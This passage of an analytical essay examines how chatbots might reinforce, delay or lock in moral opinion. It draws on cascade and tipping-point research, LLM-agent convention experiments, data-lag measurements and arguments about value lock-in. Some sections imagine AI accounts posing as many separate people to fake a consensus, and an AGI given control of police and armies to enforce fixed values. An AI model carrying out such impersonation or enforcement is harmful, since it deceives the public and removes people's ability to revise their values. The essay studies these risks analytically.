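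Suppose the three decide in turn whether to let their children be taught in a new way. Each has a private impression of whether it works, with a 70% chance of being right. Ann follows hers. Bob sees Ann's choice but not her impression. If his own impression agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob both accept the new method, Carol should accept it even if her own impression is bad, because Ann's impression was certainly good and Bob's probably was, and together they outweigh hers. The next parent can't infer Carol's impression from her choice, so he faces the same decision she did, and everyone after Carol accepts the method too.

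With p as the accuracy of each impression, the long-run probability that the group settles on the right choice is

p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, only slightly better than the 70% for one person deciding alone. If the parents could see each other's impressions as well as their choices, a large group would almost certainly get the answer right.

Information cascades break easily because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. One convincing public report on the teaching method could make parents rely on their own impressions again. By contrast, conformity that rests on punishing deviants usually becomes stronger the longer it lasts. The 1992 paper gives unmarried couples living together as an example of fragile mass behaviour, which was scandalous in the 1950s, flaunted in the 1960s and hardly noticed in the 1980s. But this history also fits preference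 falsification, since couples may always have wanted to live together and merely stopped fearing their neighbours.

| | Why people follow others | What happens to private views | What can reverse the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | Any reason | The model doesn't specify | A few more or fewer early joiners |
| Preference falsification | To avoid disapproval | They can stay the same while public statements change | A sign that many others also dislike the norm |
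| Information cascade | Others seem to know something | They move towards what others seem to believe | New evidence about the question itself |

The two reasons for following can also reinforce each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how hearing a claim repeatedly makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible. Some speakers may only be pretending to believe it, but their listeners can come to believe it sincerely. A language model that learns from public writing could pass on pretended opinions in the same way, because the text does not show which writers were sincere.

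### Committed minorities

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many determined people it takes to overturn a convention. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers joined and insisted on another.

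In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, a majority of the other participants adopted it, and in most of these groups nearly everyone did. In one pair of groups, one more confederate was enough to change the outcome.

These results are strong evidence that groups of people have tipping points, but the threshold is not always 25%. Centola and colleagues expect it to vary with the setting, and in their model it depends on how many past rounds people remember. Their participants also had no reason to care which name won. Someone who thinks abortion is murder gains little by matching a neighbour's opinion, and may put up with a lot of unpopularity rather than do so.

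Groups of language models also have tipping points, but these vary widely. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies of one model played a similar game with letters of the alphabet, usually in groups of 24. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and had no information about the whole group, yet the groups settled on a shared letter. Agents committed to another letter could then overturn the choice, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letters. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter without any committed agents.

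The variation arose because the groups developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. Llama 3.1 agents chose almost evenly between Q and M in the first round but favoured M by the third, because they reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. A developer who tested one copy of the model alone would have found no bias.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four other models and to conventions such as words for emotions. In groups of agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible through an intermediate convention. However, fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

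The agents in these experiments were choosing between labels, so the results are weak evidence of how firmly AI systems would hold a moral norm. The results are also a poor guide to how people behave. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that found language models inconsistent and biased when used in place of people in social simulations.

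### When a push fails

Tipping is less reliable when a choice signals which group someone belongs to. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* reports an experiment around the 2020 US elections in which participants earned money by coordinating their choices. The researchers then changed the incentives to favour a new norm. Groups whose options had neutral labels switched to it rapidly, but tipping was fragile in groups whose options were labelled with partisan images, even though the payments were the same. A moral question that already divides political parties is closer to the partisan condition, so estimates from neutral games may greatly exaggerate how easily opinion on it would tip.

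Campaigns can also fail by persuading the wrong people. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, modeled how communities might abandon a harmful tradition, with female genital cutting as the main example. In their post about the research, they advise policymakers not to target the people most open to change.

Threshold models help explain this surprising advice. Suppose a village has 100 families. Thirty are open to change and will abandon a practice once 20 others have, and the other 70 are more resistant and will do so once 50 others have. A campaign can persuade 20 families directly. If it picks 20 open families, the remaining 10 follow, and the change stops at 30. If it picks 20 resistant families, all 30 open families follow, which makes 50, enough to bring in everyone else. But resistant families are harder to persuade, and some may never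 agree.

The people who most readily follow a chatbot's moral advice may be those who were already closest to changing their views. If so, a chatbot could affect many users without starting a wider shift.

Partial reform also has uncertain effects. The economist Eliana La Ferrara (2025) studies families in Somalia who might replace a severe form of genital cutting with a milder one. The milder form could be a step towards abandoning the practice, or it could last because it gives people less reason to stop. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) conclude that there is no foolproof way to set off tipping, and that attempts have had mixed results.

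### Telling people what others think

An accurate account of other people's opinions is sometimes enough to change behaviour. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a survey of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and the average participant knew half of the others. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases like this, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

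The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found jobs.

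In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work from home and a higher-paid day's work outside it. Hearing that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the outside job from 18% to 33%.

Men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked with a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of opinions on other subjects, while others saw the same list with the statement about women's work added. Both groups reported only how many opinions they agreed with. The difference between the average counts gives the share who agreed with the added statement, without revealing any individual's view. That share was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

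Support for a general principle can hide disagreement about what it involves. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed students at King Saud University and also found that they underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was very different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. Anyone who reports "what people think" therefore affects the result by choosing which question to report.

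### How AI could release or hide opinions

People who are afraid to speak openly might tell a chatbot about doubts they would never mention at church or at a party meeting, and find words for them. But a private conversation doesn't show anyone else that the doubts exist, so S doesn't change. It could even prolong the silence by making it easier to bear. In the simple version of Kuran's model, a person with an x of 0.8 speaks up once expected support passes 20%. If confiding in a chatbot halved the discomfort of hiding the opinion, that threshold would rise to 35%.

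The 2026 persuasion experiments provide only indirect evidence on this, because they recorded what participants told researchers, not what they would say in front of neighbours. In a direct test, some people would discuss a sensitive norm with a chatbot, and researchers would then compare how openly they and a control group spoke about it in a meeting. The result might depend on whether users believe that a company or government can read their conversations, since those who do may hide their views from the chatbot as well.

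People also ask chatbots what the public thinks. A chatbot that answers from good anonymous surveys could reveal hidden opinion, as the researchers did in Riyadh. But if it relies on public posts, it would report the views people dare to express and make the silent majority feel even more alone. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already making public writing a worse guide to opinion. In the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, help from a chatbot made writers seem more extreme, more confident and more alike. In the 2025 simulation by Qiu, He and colleagues, language-model agents repeatedly read a summary of their own opinions, and those opinions converged.

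An accurate summary of private opinion can also work against reform. If people publicly support a new norm that they privately dislike, learning how many others feel the same could bring the old norm back.

AI can also create a false consensus by posing as many separate people. In Granovetter's stalled riot, one fake rioter is enough to restart the cascade. The two people with a threshold of 2 now see two others rioting and join, and then everyone else does. Removing the fake afterwards doesn't stop the riot, because each person now sees 99 real rioters. In Kuran's model, fake supporters could establish a norm that everyone dislikes. If every x is 0.2, people will publicly support the norm once they expect more than 80% of others to do so. Exposing the fakes would not end this support, because by then all their real neighbours would publicly support the norm too. An information cascade would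 be easier to undo, because exposing the fakes would remove the evidence that people had relied on.

Fake supporters can bring hidden opinion into the open or keep it hidden, depending on which side they take. Centola and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the Chinese government already used paid commenters to steer online discussion. In a forum with 1,000 regular members, it would take about 333 fake accounts to reach 25% of the total. A human organisation would need a large staff to do this, but software could do it easily. The experiments with groups of language models show that committed AI agents can overturn conventions among other AI agents, but not how people would respond. People who suspect that a forum is full of fakes may ignore them, but they may also dismiss real dissenters as fakes, which would make an unpopular norm harder to challenge.

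An AI adviser that repeats the official view mostly hides people's own opinions. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows how a slightly better-informed source can leave a group worse informed. Suppose a chatbot is right about the new teaching method 71% of the time, and each parent's own impression is right 70% of the time. Every parent should then follow the chatbot, so the group is right 71% of the time. Without the chatbot, later parents would have been right about 75% of the time. When parents all follow the chatbot, their choices also don't reveal their own impressions, so a later model trained on those choices would learn only the earlier chatbot's advice.

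People may discount advice from an AI they distrust, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found for models that seemed politically biased. But even if nobody believes the advice, it can show people which opinions are safe to express. A user who asks whether to defend an unmarried couple at a parish meeting, and gets the official position in reply, learns what the authorities expect. This might be enough to keep the user quiet.

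### Sudden change and reflection

Most of the people in a cascade may be acting on views they formed years earlier, even if the cascade looks thoughtless from outside. The men in Riyadh learned a true fact about their neighbours without hearing any argument about women's work. Most of them would presumably accept that fact, on reflection, as a good reason to worry less about disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein note that campaigns which set off cascades can start debates on "long-festering though rarely articulated problems", and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades.

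The same cascade can contain both honest and dishonest supporters. In the simple version of Kuran's model, people who privately favour a reform join before it has majority public support. A person with an x of 0.3 privately opposes the reform and joins only after public support passes 70%. Public support of 60% may therefore reflect what people think, but by the time it reaches 95%, people in the new minority may be hiding their opposition.

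Researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring private opinion before public opinion moves. If private support was already high, the cascade brought it into the open. If private support rose only afterwards, people were following others, and researchers would need to ask further questions to learn whether they had also found their own reasons. Repeating list experiments on the same moral questions every year would show whether the gap between private and public opinion was growing, and whether it was growing fastest among people who rely most on chatbots.

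## How often models are retrained, and how recent their data is

A chatbot can hold back moral change or push it forward, depending on how old the opinions it reflects are. The data lag is the average age of the human opinions that a model in use reflects. It depends on the retraining cadence (how often a developer updates a model or replaces it with one trained on newer data) and on how old the new data already is. Frequent retraining shortens the lag, but it also sends opinions through the feedback loop more often.

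### Lag and look-ahead

A short calculation shows how lag affects the speed of change. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Suppose support for a reform would rise by g points a year without AI. People also consult a chatbot, and each year their opinion closes a fraction k of the gap between their view and the chatbot's. If opinion rises at a steady speed v and the chatbot reflects opinion from L years ago, the chatbot is vL points behind. It therefore pulls opinion back by kvL points a year, so

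v = g − kvL, which gives v = g/(1 + kL)

Suppose k is 0.2 and the training data is half a year old when a model comes out. If the developer retrains every two years, the data ages from 0.5 to 2.5 years before the next model replaces it, so L averages 1.5 years. The last column of the table sets g to 1.7 percentage points a year, the rate at which American support for same-sex marriage grew.

| Schedule or target | L or E, in years | Speed as a share of g | Points a year if g is 1.7 |
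|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained every two years | L = 1.5 | 77% | 1.3 |
| Retrained every six months | L = 0.75 | 87% | 1.5 |
| Retrained every month | L = 0.54 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Aimed two years ahead | E = 2 | 167% | 2.8 |
| Aimed five years ahead | E = 5 | No steady speed | Keeps rising |

Monthly retraining is hardly better than retraining every six months, because the half-year delay in the data remains. As long as retraining continues, lag slows the change but doesn't stop it. If the developer stopped retraining, opinion would rise until it was g/k, or 8.5 points, ahead of the chatbot, and then stop because the backward pull would equal g.

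The last two rows of the table describe a chatbot that reflects where opinion seems to be heading, as some versions of progress alignment would. If the chatbot is E years ahead of opinion on the current trend, it pulls opinion forward, and the steady speed becomes g/(1 − kE). At E = 5, the pull adds the current speed to g, so the speed has risen by another g each time the developer measures the trend again, and most of the trend is change that the chatbot caused.

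These results depend heavily on k, which nobody has measured. Eight weeks of hidden remarks about basic income barely moved opinion, so k could be far below 0.2. If k were 0.02, a chatbot retrained every two years would slow change to 97% of its natural speed, and one aimed five years ahead would speed it up to only 111%.

### More cycles, more amplification

Retraining more often reduces lag, but it can also distort opinion more, because a model can exaggerate the opinions it learns from and the exaggeration can compound with each cycle. Suppose each cycle of training and use makes a leaning 5% stronger. With two cycles a year, a 2-point leaning would grow about 1.6 times in five years, to just over 3 points. With monthly cycles, which would nearly remove the lag, it would grow about 19 times, to 37 points.

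That comparison assumes that a month-long cycle exaggerates as much as a six-month one. It might, if the exaggeration comes from the training method. But if it comes from people talking to the chatbot between updates, a month would add only about a sixth as much, and the total after five years would be about 1.6 on either schedule. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of users' topics dropped at some GPT updates, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to compare models updated at different intervals.

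### When repeated retraining settles down

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining on data influenced by the previous model will eventually stop changing the model. They call the resulting model performatively stable.

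Their condition for reaching a stable model is

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes a little, and β measures how sharply the training signal responds to changes in the data or the model. γ measures how steeply the error rises around the best-fitting model, so a high γ limits how far the model moves when it is retrained. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, a gap of 8 units shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1, and the choice of starting model soon has little effect. If it is 1 or more, retraining may or may not settle.

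A version of the paper's coin-tossing example shows what stability means for opinion. Suppose 60% of a town would support a reform without AI, a lean of 10 points from an even split. A chatbot tells people how the town leans, and this adds a fifth of the reported lean to the original 10 points. The first report raises support to 62%, the next model learns a lean of 12 points, and its report raises support to 62.4%. After further rounds, support settles at 62.5%. The final chatbot would pass an accuracy test because it describes the town correctly, but 2.5 points of the support it reports came from the chatbots' reports.

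Retraining more often would make support reach 62.5% sooner, but would not push it any higher. The leaning that grows by 5% every cycle, however, has a multiplier of 1.05, which is above the threshold. Frequent retraining is therefore much more dangerous when the feedback exceeds the threshold.

Feedback can also make successive models swing back and forth. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen if people turned against whichever side a chatbot reported to be winning.

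The guarantee applies only when the training objective has a single, well-defined best model, which is not the case for the large neural networks behind chatbots. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences outcomes, assuming that outcomes also depend partly on something the model cannot influence, such as the quality of a video. Even if clicks depend 90% on how prominently a site displays a video and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining can end up ranking videos by quality, provided the developer penalises large predictions or rescales them after each round. With rescaling, the remaining error, measured as an angle, shrinks by about a tenth each round. Frequent retraining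 helps because reducing the error by 90% takes 22 rounds, which is under two years of monthly retraining but 44 years at one round every two years.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models. Suppose 10% of the text in each round is fresh human writing and the latest model produced the rest. After 60 rounds, only 0.2% of the first model's departure from human writing remains. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds the same amount of this mixture each round, about 69% remains. So whether a developer keeps or replaces old data can matter more than how often it retrains.

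Both results depend on a source of human opinion that models have not influenced. People who have taken moral advice from chatbots also write some of the new text used for retraining, so the feedback loop could make that text less independent of models and less able to keep them anchored to human opinion.

### How old the training data is

A stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to the age of a model's data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated how recent open models' knowledge was by measuring how well they predicted monthly versions of the same Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. One model, RedPajamas, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it predicted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its data were older than 2023. New collections of web pages contain many old copies of pages, and the filters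 that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

Developers can shift a model toward more recent data by repeating newer text in its training set. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, closely fitted Wikipedia's text from that month. Removing the repeats moved the best fit to an earlier date.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used a method that also works on closed models. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. The table shows the last such date for six models.

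| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Last sharp drop | Gap between drop and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 10 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 15 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 5 months |
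| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | January 2025 | June 2024 | 13 months |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 23 months |

Newer models may have more recent data when they are released. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that stated cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, and that a model's knowledge sometimes extends a few months past its stated cutoff.

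Claude Sonnet 4 also had a smaller drop in February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may mark the end of its first round of training. But eleven models from nine companies had a drop in the same two weeks of that month. The questions may have become harder then, or the companies may have used similar web data.

A new release does not always bring newer data. Meta released Llama 3.3 five months after Llama 3.1, but the last drop for both 70B models was in September 2023. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash seven months apart, and Mistral released Medium 3 and 3.1 three months apart, but in each pair both models had their last drop in the same month. Anthropic's newer models did have newer data. The last drop advanced by 16 months between Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025.

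Developers still commonly released models a few months apart in 2026. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of that year's Qwen models from Alibaba, versions 3.5 and 3.8. By September, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) had tested GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6. In the calculation above, a developer that releases a model every six months but refreshes the data only every two years still has an L of 1.5.

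### Do models lag behind opinion or lead it?

A model trained on recent data can still describe moral opinions from years earlier. Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no year, the estimates were closest, on average, to surveys taken some years before each country's most recent one. The lag was 7.0 years for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.0 for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 4.5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. With k at 0.2, lags of this size would cut the speed of moral change to 42–53% of g.

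These figures probably overstate the lag. Lag was measured back from the most recent survey, so random errors could make a model look out of date but never ahead. Each country had only three or four surveys, and choosing one at random would give an average lag of a little under 1.2 surveys. Claude's lag was 0.97 surveys, only slightly better than chance, and Gemini's was 0.67. When the researchers averaged the distances across countries, all four models fitted the most recent survey best.

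Saha and colleagues compared models with two international surveys in 72 countries, and the newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases. That comparison has the same bias. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the latest survey, though only among countries whose opinions the models already matched well. Overall, the evidence suggests that models are roughly current but lag by perhaps a few years in some countries.

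A model can also be behind public opinion on some values and ahead of it on others. Most of the 40 countries had been moving towards secular values and towards self-expression values such as tolerance. On average, Claude and GPT placed countries further towards self-expression than the surveys did, but also slightly further towards tradition.

Models capture current opinion better than they capture how fast it changes. Saha and colleagues took survey questions where opinion had clearly moved and asked models to estimate the answers for an earlier and a later year. In 80–87% of cases, both estimates were closer to the real answers from one year than to those from the other. When the shift was large, the models got its direction right in 82–94% of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half on democracy and social inequality.

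The four models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries where values had clearly turned back, including India, Japan and Indonesia. The models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement in only four of 24 attempts. A chatbot that relied on such estimates to look ahead would keep pushing in the old direction after opinion had turned, as American opinion on same-sex marriage did after 2023.

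All three studies concern models' estimates of what other people think. A chatbot might describe a country's opinions as they stood in 2018 and still give advice that most people there would find too progressive. To measure the lag in advice, researchers would have to compare a chatbot's own moral recommendations with dated polls on the same questions.

### Where a model's stances come from

How out of date a model's values are may depend more on post-training than on when its pretraining data ends. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

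The models' stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. When a Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

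The models thus learned their stances from earlier models' answers. If a developer trained a model on this year's news and three-year-old example conversations, the model might be up to date on current events but still give its predecessors' moral answers, and its stated cutoff would not show this.

The next stage, in which models learn from comparisons between better and worse answers, changed little with two widely used datasets. The answers in each pair usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. Raters can pass on their moral views only if the answers they compare differ morally, so this casts some doubt on Liu, Kaneko and Chu's suggestion that models may match recent opinion because present-day raters judge their answers.

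Bhatia and colleagues then built pairs of responses that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, strongly reinforced the model's existing stance but moved the model only part of the way towards a different one. This is a plausible source of amplification, but the experiment covered a single round of training, so it does not show that the effect would compound over many.

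### Faster ways to update a model

Developers can change a chatbot's moral answers without waiting for a new model. Within minutes, they can rewrite its system prompt, a standing instruction that the software adds to every conversation. They can have it retrieve recent polls, laws or articles before it answers. They can also revise the written principles that guide post-training, which requires more training but no new pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues' findings suggest that revised principles would have the most effect if developers used them to rewrite the example answers.

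Adding today's date to the system prompt would probably not be enough. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey barely changed how close the models came to its results. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year improved 20–44% of estimates and worsened a similar share. It helped on average only when opinion had changed a great deal and the prompt named the older year. A system prompt would therefore have to describe the current norm, so someone at the company would have to decide what that norm is.

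Retrieval can supply that information, but only if the chatbot recognises that it needs it. When Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama model about lead levels in workers' blood, it used older, less protective limits without warning that they might be out of date. The need for up-to-date information is even less obvious in a question about what counts as a family. Recent evidence can also be hard to find. Saha and colleagues' comparison stops at 2022 because the World Values Survey had not released its next wave when they wrote in October 2026.

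These methods could reduce lag almost to zero, but they would also let a few employees make overnight changes to the moral advice that millions of people receive, including by moving it ahead of public opinion. Users can't easily notice a new system prompt. With retrieval, a chatbot can at least show the poll or article it used and its date, so users can judge whether other people's current opinion is a good reason to change their own.

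## How permanent each outcome would be

A society may find it much harder to reverse a change in its values than a developer would to restore an old system prompt, which takes minutes. Some freezes in values would end once people trusted chatbots less, and a society can lose one value for good while its other values keep changing. Value lock-in can therefore be less permanent than moral drift, although it seems worse because it blocks later correction, which drift appears to allow.

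### The risk of freezing a serious wrong

Freezing a society's values would do more harm if those values were wrong, and the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they probably are. He thinks Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

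He argues partly by induction from history. Nearly every past society had a terrible moral blind spot, and many of its members sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet were proud of having abolished human sacrifice. People today likewise know that their values have improved, but don't know how much more they need to improve.

Williams also gives a disjunctive argument, based on the number of ways a society might be wrong. It might be mistaken about prisons, abortion, foreign aid or the treatment of animals. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States is comparable to killing a million people. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is acceptable should be only about 46% sure that all of them are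 (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46).

The result depends on how the possible errors are related. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, the chance of at least one would rise from 54% to 75%. If either all 15 practices were wrong or none were, it would be 5%. Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

His argument is about laws and institutions, but it also applies to value lock-in. He considers wrongs that harm about a million people a year. If a freeze delayed correcting such a wrong by 500 years, the wrong would harm 500 million more people. His example of a near miss is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The states never ratified it.

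Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a later blog post, defends his paper. A commenter on the post objects that future people will judge the present by their own standards, which are no truer than ours. Part of the argument holds even if the commenter is right, because some moral mistakes rest on factual ones. A society might want to protect self-aware animals without knowing that dolphins are self-aware. It would then fail by its own standards, and a freeze that shut out new evidence would prevent it from correcting the mistake.

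Williams wants societies to look for their moral mistakes and to become flexible enough to correct them quickly. The best reply, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), accepts that people may be badly wrong but argues that if they could be wrong in any direction, a flexible society could also rush into a new catastrophe. Revolutionaries have often led their countries into catastrophe, which is partly why constitutions are hard to amend. If some moral beliefs are certain enough to guide reform safely, people will also use them to restrain it, so reform will be more cautious than Williams expects.

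Williams concedes that changes made blindly are as likely to do harm as good, so his argument does not support drift. The disagreement depends on how well people can tell better values from worse ones. 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who sees the decline of slavery and torture as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. If he is right, a freeze would prevent a great deal of future progress. If those improvements owed more to luck, as some historians' accounts of abolition suggest, there is less to gain from keeping values open to change.

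### Why AI could make a freeze last

Rulers have often tried to fix their societies' values, but have usually failed in the long run. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill explains that rulers die, cannot fully control what the next generation believes, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. New technology, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He argues that advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles.

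MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an artificial general intelligence to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it control of the police and army. It would also store exact copies of the original system in several places and, as working versions learned and changed, reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty the same way, so a permanent arrangement would not require a world government.

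Copying protects well against accidents. Suppose a government keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and replaces any losses at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in one year is 1 in 10 billion. But the losses would be far from independent in a war that reached every site. Copies also preserve the original's mistakes. If the system misread the constitution from the start, checking later versions against the original would not reveal the error. The plan also assumes that developers can reliably give such a system the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

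A ruler could achieve lock-in by starting with temporary control and repeatedly extending it. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which each period in power gives a government the means to secure a longer one. A government might first secure 10 years, then 20, then 40. If the periods kept doubling, ten of them would last 10,230 years in total. Even with a 10% chance of losing power in each period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If every period lasted only 10 years, it would have the same chance of surviving just one century.

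The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the periods lengthen. MacAskill's historical examples, including the crusade against the Cathars and Stalin's purges, are good evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, but not that each success makes the next period longer. The Khmer Rouge, another of his examples, lost power within four years when Vietnam invaded Cambodia. MacAskill answers that outside rivals might no longer matter if one country dominated the world, or if defence became much easier than attack.

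### Freezes that nobody imposes

A freeze could also result from ordinary chatbot use, without any ruler planning it. Only some of the reasons to expect an imposed freeze to last would then apply.

| What makes a freeze last | A ruler imposes it | It emerges from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Officials keep running exact copies of one system | Developers replace models often, and new ones inherit values loosely through training data |
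| Error correction | The original system checks later versions | Nobody has to check new models against a fixed original |
| Enforcement | AI-controlled police and armies stop dissent | Users can disagree or change chatbots |
| Shaping successors | The ruler chooses the values of new AI systems | Many developers separately choose values that are already common |
| Lack of rivals | One power dominates, or defence is easy | Rival chatbots may share the same leanings |

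The argument that values could stay frozen for millions of years relies on exact copying, error correction and enforcement. A freeze from ordinary use of AI mostly lacks these, so the argument does not apply to it. Such a freeze might still last for decades, but in the lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues, it lasts only while trust stays above a threshold.

If developers give every new AI system the prevailing values, and parents one day gain similar control over their children's preferences, each generation could end up with much the same values as the last, without any central plan. This could slow moral progress. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may work in a similar way. In American surveys, generational replacement accounts for much of the measured change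 in opinion.

An unplanned freeze could also lead to an imposed one. People who had come to agree on their values might ask their government to protect those values with AI enforcement. MacAskill suggests that even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal norms could gradually become more extensive.

People may also want a freeze that harms them. *What is lock in* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of a "desired dystopia", whose inhabitants want their world even though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Unlike the unpopular norms in Kuran's model, a desired dystopia has no hidden opposition that could bring it down. MacAskill thinks a future dictator could create one by designing subjects who approve of the regime, so popular support would not show that a freeze had arisen freely.

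### Values that nobody wants back

People in a drifting society can still change their minds, which makes drift look easier to reverse than lock-in. But they will restore a lost value only if someone remembers it, wants it back and can persuade or outvote the rest. A society that has drifted away from privacy, for example, may contain nobody who cares about it, and so nobody who sees its loss as a mistake, whereas a frozen society may still contain dissidents who know what they are missing.

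Lost values are also unlikely to return soon by chance. Suppose a society's values consist of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and one randomly chosen answer flips every decade. The society would take 1,024 flips on average, or more than 10,000 years, to return to its original answers. Competition might restore a value that helped societies survive, but Hanson argues that this kind of selection has weakened.

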